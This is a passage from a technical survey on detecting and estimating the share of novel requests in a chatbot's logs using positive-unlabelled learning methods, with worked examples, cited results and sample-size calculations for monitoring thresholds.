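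The proof compares two chatbots whose logs are almost always indistinguishable. Suppose a rule returns a number below 1 more than a fraction δ of the time for the first chatbot, which has a million logged requests. Suppose also that one kind of nominal request has a probability of one in a trillion and that novel requests never resemble it. The second chatbot has the same traffic, except that this kind of request never occurs. Because its traffic never includes something that P0 produces, the traffic as a whole is a proper novelty distribution relative to P0, and its π is 1. But the chance that a million requests to the first chatbot include the missing kind is at most about one in a million. The rule will therefore return a number below 1 almost as often for the second chatbot, even though the correct value there is 1.

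The second chatbot is contrived, and few people would call its traffic entirely novel. But the argument rules out any guarantee that holds for all distributions, and real novelties can also closely resemble ordinary requests. Blanchard and colleagues note that an upper bound is possible in one case, when there are only finitely many different items. Texts of limited length meet this condition, but there are far too many of them for it to help.

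The theorem also implies that, for any point estimator and any sample sizes, there are distributions on which the average error is about one-sixth or more. Blanchard and colleagues construct an estimator that converges to π* as both samples grow, but convergence can be arbitrarily slow. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2021) adds that this estimator is computationally infeasible.

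A monitor can detect novelties but cannot rule them out, because a lower bound of zero may mean that there are none, that the samples are too small, or that the detector misses them. An upper limit has to come from other information, and Liu and colleagues suggest domain knowledge, earlier data or inspecting a sample. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen requests and find nothing novel, π is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 requests. Both figures assume that the reviewers recognise every novelty they read.

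### Four ways to estimate π

Most estimators come from PU learning, where papers usually estimate the nominal share, 1 − π. Each needs some assumption that makes π identifiable.

In *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Elkan and Noto (2008) start with a single pool of items, some of which are labelled nominal. They assume that every nominal item has the same chance c of being labelled. They train a classifier to predict whether an item has a label, then average its output over held-out labelled items. If those items are unmistakably nominal, the average estimates c. Dividing the labelled fraction of the pool by c gives the nominal share. With 19% of the pool labelled and c = 0.2, the nominal share is 95% and the novel share π is 5%.

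This calculation magnifies errors when π is small. In a simulation with 20 labelled validation items, Elkan and Noto estimated c at 0.193 when the true value was 0.2. In the example, this small error would reduce the estimate of π from 5% to about 1.5%. Overlap between the classes also biases the method, because nominal items that could be novel get lower outputs, which makes the estimates of both c and π too small.

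The sampling assumption is a poor fit for monitoring. The obvious way to label a random draw of the nominal items in a log is to have people review a random part of the log, but they could then count the novel items directly. Elkan and Noto state that the share of novel items cannot be identified when the labelled and unlabelled samples are drawn separately, as they are in monitoring. Blanchard and colleagues show, however, that separate samples do identify this share, π, when P1 is proper.

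Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions*, work with separate samples and try out candidate values of π. For a candidate a, they subtract the nominal part from the unlabelled data and see what remains:

Q_a = (P_X − (1 − a)P0) / a.

If a is below π*, too much has been removed, and Q_a has negative probabilities somewhere. To detect this from samples, the method represents each distribution as a point in a high-dimensional space, using a kernel (a function that measures how similar two items are). An optimiser then computes the distance from Q_a to the nearest point that represents a valid distribution. In theory, the distance is zero for every a from π* upwards and grows as a falls below π*. Sampling noise blurs the turning point, so the method needs a cutoff. The KM1 version applies the cutoff to the distance, and the KM2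 version applies it to the slope of the distance.

Both estimates converge at a rate of one over the square root of the smaller sample size if the kernel can represent a function that separates the classes well enough. The function must take nearly its lowest value on novel items and be higher on average, by a fixed margin, on nominal ones. The sample size that the theorem for KM1 requires grows as 1/π², so the guarantee needs far more data when novelties are rare. For π = 1%, a margin of 1 and 80% confidence, it needs more than four million items per sample. The optimiser uses the similarity of every pair of items, or about 74 trillion numbers at that size. The method may work with less data than the theorem requires, but Garg and colleagues also found that it scales poorly.

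The third method, which Clayton Scott proposed in 2015, turns the lower bound into an estimate. It uses the ROC curve for trusted against unlabelled data, which has R0 on the horizontal axis and the flagged fraction of unlabelled data, 1 − R_X, on the vertical axis for every threshold of a classifier. A line from any point on the curve to the corner (1, 1) has slope R_X/(1 − R0), so one minus the smallest slope is the best lower bound from that classifier.

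Near the corner, a few items determine the slope. If three trusted items and one unlabelled item remain unflagged in samples of equal size, the slope is 1/3 and π appears to be 67%. Scott therefore replaced the measured rates with cautious binomial limits. According to Garg and colleagues, his implementation does not adjust these limits for searching over many thresholds, because the adjustment made the estimates much more biased. Without it, the estimates have no formal guarantee.

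Garg and colleagues' own method, Best-Bin Estimation (BBE), uses the same ratio. They train a classifier to distinguish trusted from unlabelled data, then score held-out items from both samples by how nominal they look. The "top bin" contains the items that score above some cutoff. If it holds 40% of trusted items and 39.6% of unlabelled ones, the ratio is 0.99 and π is 1%. BBE picks the cutoff that minimises the ratio plus a margin of error, because including the margin prevents it from choosing a tiny bin. The final estimate uses the ratio without the margin, whereas Scott's method keeps the cautious limits in its estimate.

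BBE is consistent if some top bin contains a fixed fraction of the nominal items and no novel ones. The classifier only has to isolate such a bin, so it need not be optimal or produce correct probabilities. If some novel items get into the bin, the estimate of π is too low by the factor that limits any lower bound.

Garg and colleagues tested BBE with π at 50%. On film reviews scored by the language model BERT, its average error was 1.1 percentage points, compared with 12 for Elkan and Noto's method. On CIFAR-10, split into five nominal and five novel classes, the errors were 9.1 points for BBE, 16.8 for KM2 and 19.2 for Elkan and Noto's method. BBE also beat the slope method on all four image tasks where the researchers compared the two. But for these BBE figures, they used the true labels to pick the best point to stop training the networks. A monitor doesn't have those labels, and the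 estimates got worse as the networks memorised the unlabelled data.

### Nine estimators compared

Liu and colleagues compared nine estimators, not including BBE, with novel shares of 10%, 20% and 40% and 100 to 1,000 items per sample. Their synthetic items had nine features, and novel items had unusually high values in three or four of them. They ran KM1 and KM2 on the raw features and on scores from an anomaly detector. Four other methods follow *A Flexible Procedure for Mixture Proportion Estimation in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Lin, 2018), which reduces each item to a classifier score before estimating the share.

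| Estimators | How they work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| KM1 and KM2 on raw features | Kernel distance | Too high, severely so when π and the samples were small |
| KM1 and KM2 on anomaly scores | Kernel distance | Too high, but slightly better |
| ROC and C-ROC | Smallest slope, with two different classifiers | Too low |
| C-PS | Smallest π that leaves a nearly valid distribution of novel scores | Closer to the truth with more data |
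| Bootstrap | As C-PS, with simulated samples to decide what counts as "nearly" | Too high |
| SPY | Plants trusted items among the unlabelled ones to find reliable novelties, then trains a second classifier | No closer to the truth with more data |

All the estimators except SPY approached the true share of novel data as the samples grew. An operator who overestimates the share will set a lower alarm threshold and get more false alarms, while one who underestimates it will miss more novelties.

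Liu and colleagues then ran five of the estimators on six standard data sets with 802 to 10,000 items per sample, leaving out the kernel methods because they took too much computation. SPY consistently overestimated π. The other four performed similarly, except that the bootstrap method they had introduced seriously underestimated π on one data set where the anomaly detector worked badly. The researchers advise computing the bootstrap, C-PS and C-ROC estimates together, then using the bootstrap if all three agree and C-ROC otherwise.

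### Recent estimators and very small shares

Some newer estimators make stronger assumptions to get more precise statements. *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025) restricts the form of the ratio between the two classes' densities and proves that the estimated share is approximately normally distributed in large samples. This allows an approximate upper limit on the share, but the limit's accuracy depends on how well the model fits. Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre (2025), in *Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data*, use a kernel method with an explicit solution and an error bound that can be calculated in practice. Blanchard and colleagues' theorem implies that, for a monitor's two samples, no informative bound of this kind can hold for every distribution.

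*Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026) addresses the case where both samples are mixtures with different shares, as when an operator's trusted sample contains some novelties. Older tools remain in use. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) relies on BBE, and *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) starts from a lower bound for each of several known classes.

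Few tests have used novel shares below 1%. Liu and colleagues tested no share below 10%, and their bootstrap method tries candidate shares in steps of 0.5%, so it could not return an estimate of 0.01%. Garg and colleagues left the smallest novel shares out of their results for CIFAR-10 and the film reviews because every method gave trivial estimates at those shares. One reason for the lack of tests may be that PU learning was developed for a different task, finding the unlabelled members of a known class in a large database, whereas nearly all of a monitor's unlabelled data belongs to the known class.

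Small shares of novel data take very large samples to estimate. If the top bin is perfectly pure and contains 40% of nominal items, a rough calculation shows that BBE would need about three million held-out items in each sample to estimate a π of 1% with a standard error of a tenth of its value. It would need about 30 billion to estimate the chatbot's π of 0.01% with the same relative precision. The method estimates π from a tiny shortfall in the bin's large count, and the noise in that count can hide the shortfall.

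The lower bound from a detector with few false alarms needs much less data, because the excess is measured in a small count of flagged items. With a false positive rate of 0.1% and 80% recall, about 33 million items in each sample would be enough to measure the chatbot's excess of 0.008 percentage points to within a tenth. The bound would still leave out the fifth of novelties that the detector misses. A month of logs would nearly supply the unlabelled sample, but an operator is unlikely to have 33 million trusted requests to compare it with.

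## Training neural networks without examples of novelties

For images and text, the classifier that separates trusted from unlabelled data will usually be a neural network, because a network can learn its own representation of the items. But a large network can also memorize its training data, which is more harmful here than usual.

### How a network memorises its samples

Suppose π is 1% and an operator trains a network to tell 100,000 trusted requests (class 0) from 100,000 unlabelled ones (class 1). About 99,000 of the requests in class 1 are nominal. An ideal classifier would give most of them a score just under 50%, but a network with more parameters than training items can memorise which sample each request came from. Garg and colleagues warn that such a network confidently assigns the unlabelled nominal items to the wrong class and that this can severely hurt its performance on new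 data.

Splitting the logs so that the network never scores requests it trained on solves only part of the problem. Memorisation still adds noise to the scores of new requests, because an ordinary request can score high merely by resembling a memorised log entry. These high scores raise the threshold that the operator sets using held-out trusted items, so the detector misses more novelties.

Memorisation takes time. The network can learn regions that contain only novelties sooner, because nothing there opposes the label 1, whereas the effects of the labels 0 and 1 largely cancel out where both samples contain ordinary requests. Garg and colleagues saw this in tests where half the unlabelled data were novel. The network separated novel from ordinary data well early in training and worse later. But it is hard to know when to stop training. When they stopped once the loss on held-out trusted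 and unlabelled data no longer fell, the networks were badly undertrained.

### Correcting the loss

One remedy changes what the network minimises. With true labels, the operator would minimise

(1 − π)N0 + πV1,

where N0 is the average loss on nominal items when the right answer is "nominal", and V1 is the average loss on novel items when the right answer is "novel". There is no sample from which to estimate V1. But the operator can compute the loss that trusted items would incur if the right answer for them were "novel", V0, and do the same for unlabelled items, V_X. The mixture model gives V_X = (1 − π)V0 + πV1, so the loss becomes

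(1 − π)N0 + V_X − (1 − π)V0.

Marthinus du Plessis and colleagues derived this formula in 2014 and 2015. For any fixed network, it is an unbiased estimate of the true loss. It needs a value for π, which the operator has to estimate separately.

The estimate stops being unbiased once a flexible network trains on it. The estimate of πV1, V_X − (1 − π)V0, can be negative even though the true value cannot. If the loss ranges from 0 to 1 and the network memorises both samples, V_X falls to 0 and V0 rises to 1. At π = 1%, the estimated loss is then −0.99. If the loss has no upper limit, the estimate can fall indefinitely.

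Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, replaced the estimate of the novel part with zero whenever it is negative:

(1 − π)N0 + max{0, V_X − (1 − π)V0}.

Training goes through the data in small batches. If the novel part is non-negative in a batch, the training step reduces the whole loss as usual. If the novel part is below a tolerance −β, the step instead raises it, which undoes some of the memorisation.

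Kiryo and colleagues illustrated the effect on handwritten digits, with even digits as the labelled class. They used 100 labelled images and 59,900 unlabelled ones, about half of them odd. The uncorrected estimate kept falling during training and went negative. The network trained with it ended up with a higher test loss than one trained on only 100 even and 50 odd labelled digits. The non-negative version had the lowest test loss of the three.

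That experiment had a novel share of about 50%. At small shares, the novel part of the loss is a small difference between two much larger numbers. If π is 1%, V0 is 0.900 and V1 is 0.300, then V_X is 0.894 and the novel part is 0.894 − 0.891 = 0.003. If the losses of individual items have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of this difference is about 0.013 for a batch of 500 trusted and 500 unlabelled items. The result would be negative in about 40% of batches even if the network had memorised nothing. A tolerance of 0.03 would prevent most of these false corrections, but it is ten times the quantity the operator wants to measure.

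Measuring the novel part to within a tenth of its value would take about 880,000 items in each sample, or nearly nine billion at the chatbot's π of 0.01%. The noise shrinks as the detector becomes more confident and its losses on nominal items become more alike, but the convergence rates that Kiryo and colleagues give lead to a similar conclusion. Ignoring constants, 100 labelled novelties would give as precise an estimate of the novel part at π = 1% as about four million items in each sample.

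The corrected loss is also designed to minimise the overall error rate, which is not quite the right goal for a monitor. At π = 1%, a detector that calls everything nominal is wrong only 1% of the time, so the loss rewards flagging an item only if it is at least 99 times as likely under P1 as under P0. An operator who will accept many false alarms for each novelty caught has to lower the threshold after training, and the network may not rank items accurately below the cutoff it was trained for.

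*Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) observes that the estimated novel part can fall far below zero and proposes another non-negative estimate for data with very unequal classes.

### Discarding the unlabelled items that look nominal

Garg and colleagues take a more direct approach and remove the items that the network should not memorise. Their procedure alternates between estimating π and training the network:

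1. Train the network for a while to separate trusted from unlabelled data, holding out part of both samples.
2. Estimate π by applying Best-Bin Estimation to the held-out data.
3. Rank the unlabelled training items by how nominal they look and set aside the top 1 − π of them.
4. Train for one pass on the trusted items against the unlabelled items that remain.
5. Return to step 2, with all the unlabelled items back in the ranking, until the training error settles.

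If π is 50%, each pass drops half the unlabelled items. A novelty that one pass wrongly discards can come back in the next. A better estimate of π makes the remaining set purer, which improves the network, and a better network gives a better estimate.

In the 2021 tests, half of the unlabelled data were novel. On CIFAR-10, with five nominal and five novel classes, the procedure misclassified 17.3% of held-out images, compared with 22.8% for the non-negative loss, even though the latter was given the true π. On film reviews, the error rates were much closer, at 12.4% and 13.8%. The procedure also reduced the average error in π on CIFAR-10 to 2.6 percentage points, from 9.1 with a single round of Best-Bin Estimation. With a simpler network on the same images, however, its error in π was 22.5 points, which was worse than with a single round.

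When novelties are rare, it is harder to estimate their share, π, and to discard the nominal requests. Suppose a million logged requests contain 100 novelties. The procedure should keep 100 requests, but if it overestimates π at 1%, it keeps 10,000, and at least 99% of them are nominal. If it estimates π at zero, it discards everything. Garg and colleagues included the initial training in step 1 because early estimates often put the nominal share close to 100%, which left nothing to train on. A chatbot's true nominal share is close to 100%, so its operator could not tell from the estimate whether this failure had occurred.

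### Ensembles that disagree on novelties

Țifrea and colleagues use the order in which networks learn to detect novelties. Their method needs a trusted sample sorted into classes, such as X-rays labelled by diagnosis. A chatbot operator might sort trusted requests into topics, such as cooking, coding and travel, and train a network to recognise the topics.

The operator then makes several copies of this network. They label every unlabelled request "cooking" for the first copy, "coding" for the next, and "travel" for another. They train each copy a little further on the correctly labelled trusted requests and the arbitrarily labelled logs. An ordinary travel request in the logs resembles many trusted requests labelled "travel", so all the copies continue to classify it as travel for some time. A new kind of request doesn't resemble the trusted requests in this way, so each copy soon learns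 to assign it the arbitrary label. The copies therefore agree on nominal requests and disagree on novel ones.

Training must last long enough for the copies to disagree on novel items, but not so long that they also disagree on nominal ones. The operator stops when accuracy on held-out trusted items is highest, because accuracy falls once a copy starts applying its arbitrary label to nominal items. An item's novelty score is the average distance between the copies' predicted probabilities over all pairs of copies. It runs from 0, when all the copies predict the same probabilities, to 1, when no two copies give any probability to the same class.

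Țifrea and colleagues prove that a suitable stopping time exists for a two-layer network if the data fall into clusters of similar size and each cluster contains a single class. Real novelties may form smaller clusters than nominal data, but the method still worked in experiments where this condition did not hold.

In each case, half the classes of a standard image dataset were nominal and half were novel. In the main experiments, half of the unlabelled images were novel. The table gives the false positive rate, in per cent, at the threshold that catches 95% of the novel images.

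| Images | Disagreement | Trusted-vs-unlabelled classifier, stopped early | Ensemble without unlabelled data | Non-negative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 27 | 60 | 31 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43 | 57 | 61 | 89 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59 | 87 | 65 | 94 |

The non-negative loss had an advantage in this comparison, because Țifrea and colleagues gave it the true π. Disagreement still did as well or better in all three cases. It also reached an average AUC of 0.91 on a set of medical images, compared with 0.85 for the best earlier method. But a false positive rate of 43% is far too high for a monitor. These novelties were hard to recognise, and catching 95% of them is a demanding target, so a monitor would have to operate at much lower recall.

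Very small shares of new requests are also a problem. A handful in a million has little effect on training, which may stop before the copies learn to assign their arbitrary labels to those requests.

### Filtering first, then training

Another family of methods picks out likely novelties and trains on them. Its forerunner, WOODS, does no such filtering. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022) introduced WOODS, which adapts Blanchard and colleagues' reduction to networks that also sort nominal items into classes. "OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, another term for novel. Training minimises the fraction of unlabelled items that the network classifies as nominal, while keeping the fraction of trusted items it flags as novel to at most α and its error in sorting trusted items into classes to at most a set value.

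Networks cannot train directly on counts of errors, so WOODS replaces them with smooth losses and adds a penalty for exceeding either limit. After each pass through the data, it adjusts the penalties and increases the weight of any penalty whose limit the network exceeds by more than a small tolerance. Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove a bound on the excess missed-novelty loss that grows as 1/π, like the bound for simpler classifiers.

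The bound assumes that the network cannot fit arbitrary labels, but large networks can. Katz-Samuels and colleagues try to limit memorisation by penalising large weights, using a low learning rate and starting with a network already trained on the nominal classes. They conjecture that training the network to classify nominal items at the same time also helps.

*How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAL ("Separate And Learn"), which uses gradients to filter the unlabelled data. An item's gradient lists how strongly the loss on that item would change with each parameter of the network. After the network is trained on nominal data, the gradients of nominal items tend to be small, while those of novel items can be large and point in a shared direction.

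SAL works as follows:

1. Train a network to sort the trusted items into their classes, and compute the average gradient over those items.
2. For each unlabelled item, treat the network's own prediction as the correct label, compute the gradient, and subtract the trusted average.
3. Find the top singular vector of these differences. This is the direction along which the squared projections of all the unlabelled items add up to the largest total.
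4. Score each item by its squared projection on that direction, and keep as candidates those that score above 95% of trusted items.
5. Train a detector to separate the trusted items from the candidates, while it continues to learn the nominal classes.

Du and colleagues used CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as nominal data and five other image collections as novelties, one at a time, with π at 10%. The table gives the percentage of novelties missed at a false positive rate of 5%, averaged over the five collections.

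| Method | Uses unlabelled data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest trusted images (KNN+) | No | 10.3 | 46.4 |
| Outlier exposure, with the unlabelled data as outliers | Yes | 7.4 | 18.9 |
| WOODS | Yes | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| SAL | Yes | 0.7 | 1.9 |

Both the gradient's direction and the final training matter. When Du and colleagues scored items by the gradient's overall size instead, the rate on CIFAR-100 rose from 1.9% to 23.8%. When they skipped the final training and used the projection score as the detector, it rose to 33.6%.

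The low rates also depend on the novelties being very different from the nominal images and coming from the same collection as the novelties in the unlabelled data. With CIFAR-10 as nominal data and CIFAR-100 as the novelties, which look much more alike, SAL missed 24.5% and WOODS 38.9%. In another test, the unlabelled data contained a broad collection of random images, and SAL was tested on other collections. It missed 11.6% of texture images, compared with 0.9% when the unlabelled data had included textures. So a detector trained on last month's logs may do much worse on a kind of request that first appears this month.

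SAL is one of the few methods tested at several shares of novel data. Du and colleagues measured how often its filter made mistakes, using CIFAR-100 as nominal data and textures as novelties. The fourth column gives the share of candidates that were novel, which can be calculated from the first three columns.

| π | Novelties the filter missed | Nominal items it kept | Candidates that were novel | Missed by final detector |
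|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 4.7% | 94% | 5.6% |
| 20% | 22% | 4.5% | 81% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 30% | 3.7% | 68% | 5.7% |
| 5% | 37% | 3.1% | 52% | 5.8% |

The final detector performed well even when almost half of the candidates were nominal, but far more of them would be nominal if novelties were rarer. If the filter's error rates stayed at 5%, only 17% of candidates would be novel at π = 1%, and 0.2% at the chatbot's 0.01%. Most candidates would then be nominal items with unusual gradients, so the final detector would mostly learn to flag unusual but nominal requests. A stricter filter would let fewer of these through but miss more novelties.

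Rare novelties also have less influence on the direction that SAL uses. For their squared projections to outweigh those of nominal items, a typical novel item must project about √((1 − π)/π) times as far. That is 3 times as far if 10% of items are novel (π = 10%), but 100 times if 0.01% are. The theory guarantees little here, because its bound on the novelties missed by the filter includes a term proportional to √(d/(π²n)), where d is the number of parameters and n the number of trusted items. This term is small only if n is much larger than d/π², but large networks often have more parameters than training items.

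*Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) replaces the singular vector with medians. It takes the median of each gradient component over the unlabelled items and measures how far these medians lie from the average trusted gradient. For each item, it calculates how much closer the medians would be to that average without the item. It moves the items whose removal would bring the medians closest to the candidates, and repeats until further removals change little. The final training is the same as in SAL.

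A median depends only on how many values lie on each side of it, so removing a value just above the median shifts it as much as removing one far above it. This prevents a few extreme items from distorting the result, but a novelty then stands out only if it lies on the far side of the median in many components at once.

When half of the unlabelled data was novel and the false positive rate was 5%, Medix missed 0.8% of novelties on CIFAR-10 and 5.4% on CIFAR-100, while WOODS missed 3.4% and 6.7%. The main comparison omits SAL, so it does not show that medians work better than singular vectors. In separate experiments on CIFAR-100 with textures, also with half of the unlabelled data novel, SAL missed 5.6% and Medix missed 8.0%.

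Abbas and colleagues also prove error bounds, but for an ideal version of the filter that is too slow to compute. Their bound on missed novelties includes the term (1 − π)/(2π), where π is the fraction of the unlabelled data that is novel. This term is 1 or more whenever π is a third or less. The bound on nominal items wrongly removed includes π/(1 − π), which reaches 1 at π = 50%. Both bounds can be informative at once only if between a third and a half of the unlabelled data are novel. If that many of a chatbot's requests were novel, its operators would probably notice without a detector.

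Recent tests have moved beyond small standard images. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) applies WOODS to photographs of plant diseases and describes WOODS's assumptions about data as the most realistic of any method in the study. But the novelties come from ImageNet-O, a general collection of photographs. A new plant disease would look much more like the nominal data than these photographs do.

### Labels hidden in model selection

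None of these methods trains on labelled novelties, but researchers also have to choose settings such as the learning rate and when to stop training. If they choose the settings that work best on labelled novelties, the reported results depend on information that an operator does not have. Abbas and colleagues, for example, chose two settings of the Medix filter to maximise its performance on novelties. They report that the results are not very sensitive to these settings, so the advantage may be small. Garg and colleagues used true labels to decide when to stop training, which helped several older methods but not the discarding procedure, so that comparison favours the older methods.

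Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, measured how much such labels matter. They ran 17 PU methods on two image datasets and two tabular datasets, and chose each method's settings in three ways. The first used accuracy on validation data with true labels. The second used "proxy accuracy", which needs only trusted data, unlabelled data and π, and on average ranks detectors in the same order as true accuracy. The third used "proxy AUC", which is the AUC for telling trusted from unlabelled items and does not need π.

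The table gives test accuracy, in per cent, for four of the methods on CIFAR-10. "Discarding" is Garg and colleagues' method with π known. VPU and Holistic-PU are other PU methods; Holistic-PU selects likely novelties from the unlabelled data.

| Method | Chosen with true labels | Chosen by proxy accuracy | Chosen by proxy AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding | 86.5 | 85.5 | 83.3 |
| Non-negative loss | 82.4 | 82.0 | 75.6 |
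| VPU | 85.8 | 84.9 | 65.7 |
| Holistic-PU | 81.8 | 50.2 | 50.0 |

When Wang and colleagues chose settings by proxy accuracy, most methods lost only a point or two of accuracy, but Holistic-PU fell to the level of guessing. Its published performance may therefore be unattainable without labelled novelties. The large accuracy drops under proxy AUC can matter less for a monitor, which sets its cutoff separately. VPU's accuracy fell to 65.7% because its cutoff was wrong, but it still ranked items well, with a true AUC of 0.929, as high as when settings were chosen with true labels. Holistic-PU's AUC also fell, from 0.906 to 0.695.

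Wang and colleagues found another flaw in earlier comparisons. Researchers often take the labelled nominal items out of the same pool that they then use as unlabelled data. This raises the share of novel items left in the pool, and methods designed for two samples drawn separately, as they are in monitoring, lose accuracy. Putting the labelled items back when computing the loss on unlabelled data fixes the problem. It raised the accuracy of the non-negative loss on CIFAR-10 from 82.0% to 85.5%, level with discarding. On a set of larger photographs, discarding was still more accurate, at 78.8% against 76.5%. No method was best on every data set and measure, and some of the early, simple ones did well.

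Proxy AUC is also less reliable when novelties are rare. Its expected value is (1 − π)/2 plus π times the true AUC. At π = 1%, two detectors with true AUCs of 0.9 and 0.8 have expected proxy AUCs of 0.504 and 0.503. With 10,000 items in each validation sample, chance shifts each value by about 0.004, so the operator could easily pick the worse detector.

This difficulty doesn't show up in the benchmarks because they contain so many novelties. The novel share is 10% in the main results for WOODS and SAL, and 50% in those for discarding, disagreement and Medix. Even the smallest share Du and colleagues tested, 5%, is 500 times the chatbot's. The usual false positive rate of 5% is also far too high for a monitor, because a million requests a day would produce about 50,000 false alarms.

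An operator can test more realistically by using a known kind of request as a stand-in for novelties. They remove all requests about, say, tax returns from the trusted sample and the logs, then put a few back so that they make up 0.01% of the logs. The operator knows which requests these are, so they can measure recall and choose settings at a realistic share of novelties and a realistic false positive rate. Repeating the test with other kinds of request helps the operator avoid choosing settings that suit tax returns in particular, although real novelties may still be harder to detect than any of the stand-ins.

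## Choosing a threshold that limits missed novelties

Trusted data alone are enough to set a threshold with a chosen false positive rate. But that threshold could catch 90% of novelties or 10%, depending on how novel items score, and the trusted sample contains no novel items to estimate this from.

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, showed how to use unlabelled data to choose a threshold that limits missed novelties. The operator sets the share of novelties they are willing to miss and accepts however many false alarms result. Blanchard and colleagues had instead limited false alarms and then tried to miss as few novelties as possible. Liu and colleagues' longer 2022 paper adds more experiments and an analysis of unequal sample sizes.

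### Recovering the scores of novel items

Take any detector that gives each item a score. Let F0(t) be the fraction of nominal items that score t or less, F1(t) the same fraction for novel items, and F_X(t) for unlabelled items. The mixture model gives F_X = (1 − π)F0 + πF1, and so

F1 = (F_X − (1 − π)F0) / π.

The operator can measure F0 on the trusted sample and F_X on the unlabelled one. If they also know π, they can estimate F1, the distribution of novel items' scores, without identifying any novel items. To miss at most a fraction q of novelties, they set the threshold at the q-quantile of F1, the score at or below which a fraction q of novel items fall. In practice, they take the largest observed score t at which the estimated F1(t) is at most q, and flag everything above it. They use the largest such score because a higher threshold means fewer false alarms.

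Suppose a detector gives each of 100 trusted and 100 unlabelled requests a whole-number score from 1 to 6, and π is 20%. About 80 of the unlabelled requests are then nominal.

| Score t | Trusted requests scoring t or less | Unlabelled requests scoring t or less | Nominal ones expected among these | Remainder (novel) | Estimate of F1(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 32 | 32 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 70 | 57 | 56 | 1 | 5% |
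| 3 | 85 | 70 | 68 | 2 | 10% |
| 4 | 95 | 82 | 76 | 6 | 30% |
| 5 | 100 | 92 | 80 | 12 | 60% |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 100% |

In the row for a score of 3, 85% of the 80 nominal requests, or 68, score 3 or less. Since 70 unlabelled requests score 3 or less, the other two must be novel, and they are 10% of the 20 novelties. An operator who wants to catch 90% of novelties therefore flags every score above 3. This produces 30 alarms among the unlabelled requests, about 18 of them correct, and the false positive rate is 15%.

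The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the data. If one more unlabelled request had scored 3 instead of 4, the estimate in that row would have been 15%. The operator would then have had to lower the threshold to 2, doubling the false positive rate to 30%. Any error in F_X is divided by π, and any error in F0 by nearly as much, so the same error changes the estimate far more when novelties are rare.

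Noise can also make the estimate of F1 negative, or make it fall as the score rises, which no true distribution can do. Liu and colleagues tried replacing the estimate with the nearest curve that never falls and stays between 0 and 1. In simulations with π at 1% and 10,000 items per sample, this raised average recall from 92% to 98% but also raised the average false positive rate from 5% to 50%, so they kept the raw estimate.

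### How much data the guarantee needs

The guarantee is of a kind known as "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Theorem 1 says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the threshold will catch at least a fraction 1 − q − ε of novelties if each sample contains n items and

n > ½ ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − π)/π)².

The proof uses Pascal Massart's inequality, which limits the largest gap at any score between a measured distribution and the true one. The subtraction multiplies the gap in F_X by 1/π and the gap in F0 by (1 − π)/π. These factors add up to (2 − π)/π, so if neither gap exceeds επ/(2 − π), the estimate of F1 is within ε of the truth at every score. The theorem assumes independent draws and continuous score distributions.

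For 95% confidence and a margin ε of five percentage points, the first two factors come to about 874. If q is also 5%, the operator aims for 95% recall and is guaranteed 90%. The middle column below gives the required size of each sample.

| π | Items in each sample, if equal | Trusted items needed with unlimited unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 315,000 | 60,000 |
| 1% | 34.6 million | 7.2 million |
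| 0.1% | 3.5 billion | 740 million |
| 0.01% | 350 billion | 74 billion |

A chatbot with a million requests a day would log 34.6 million in five weeks. At its actual π of 0.01%, it would need more than 900 years to log enough requests.

The last column comes from the formula that Liu and colleagues give for samples of different sizes. With n_X unlabelled and n_0 trusted items, the smallest margin is

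ε = (1/π) √(ln(2/δ_X) / 2n_X) + ((1 − π)/π) √(ln(2/δ_0) / 2n_0),

where δ_X and δ_0 are the risks of error allowed for the two samples and add up to δ. An endless stream shrinks the first term to nothing but leaves the second as it was. At π = 1%, the operator still needs about 7.2 million trusted items, roughly a fifth of what equal samples would require.

Liu and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed total number of items between the two samples. The split should be close to equal when π is small, and unlabelled data should make up most of the total only when π is large. This calculation assumes that all items are equally easy to obtain, but a monitor can collect logs with almost no effort, while each trusted item may need a reviewer.

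Enriching the unlabelled sample with novel items would help more. The threshold remains valid if the novel share later changes, provided that novel items still follow P1, so the operator can set it on data with an unusually high π. Using logs from a source where 10% of requests are novel, instead of 1%, would cut the requirement from 34.6 million to 315,000. But the source must have the same P0 and P1 as ordinary traffic, so the operator can't just pick requests that look suspicious.

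All these figures are worst-case bounds that hold for every pair of distributions and every score at once, although the operator only needs an accurate estimate near the threshold. If the detector is good, few nominal items score that high, and their count varies little between samples. Suppose π is 1% and the detector has a false positive rate of 1% at 95% recall. By a rough calculation, about 300,000 items in each sample would be enough to ensure, with 95% confidence, that recall is overestimated by no more than five points. For the chatbot's detector, with 80% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the same calculation gives about 220 million instead of 350 billion, which is still more trusted requests than all but a few operators could assemble.

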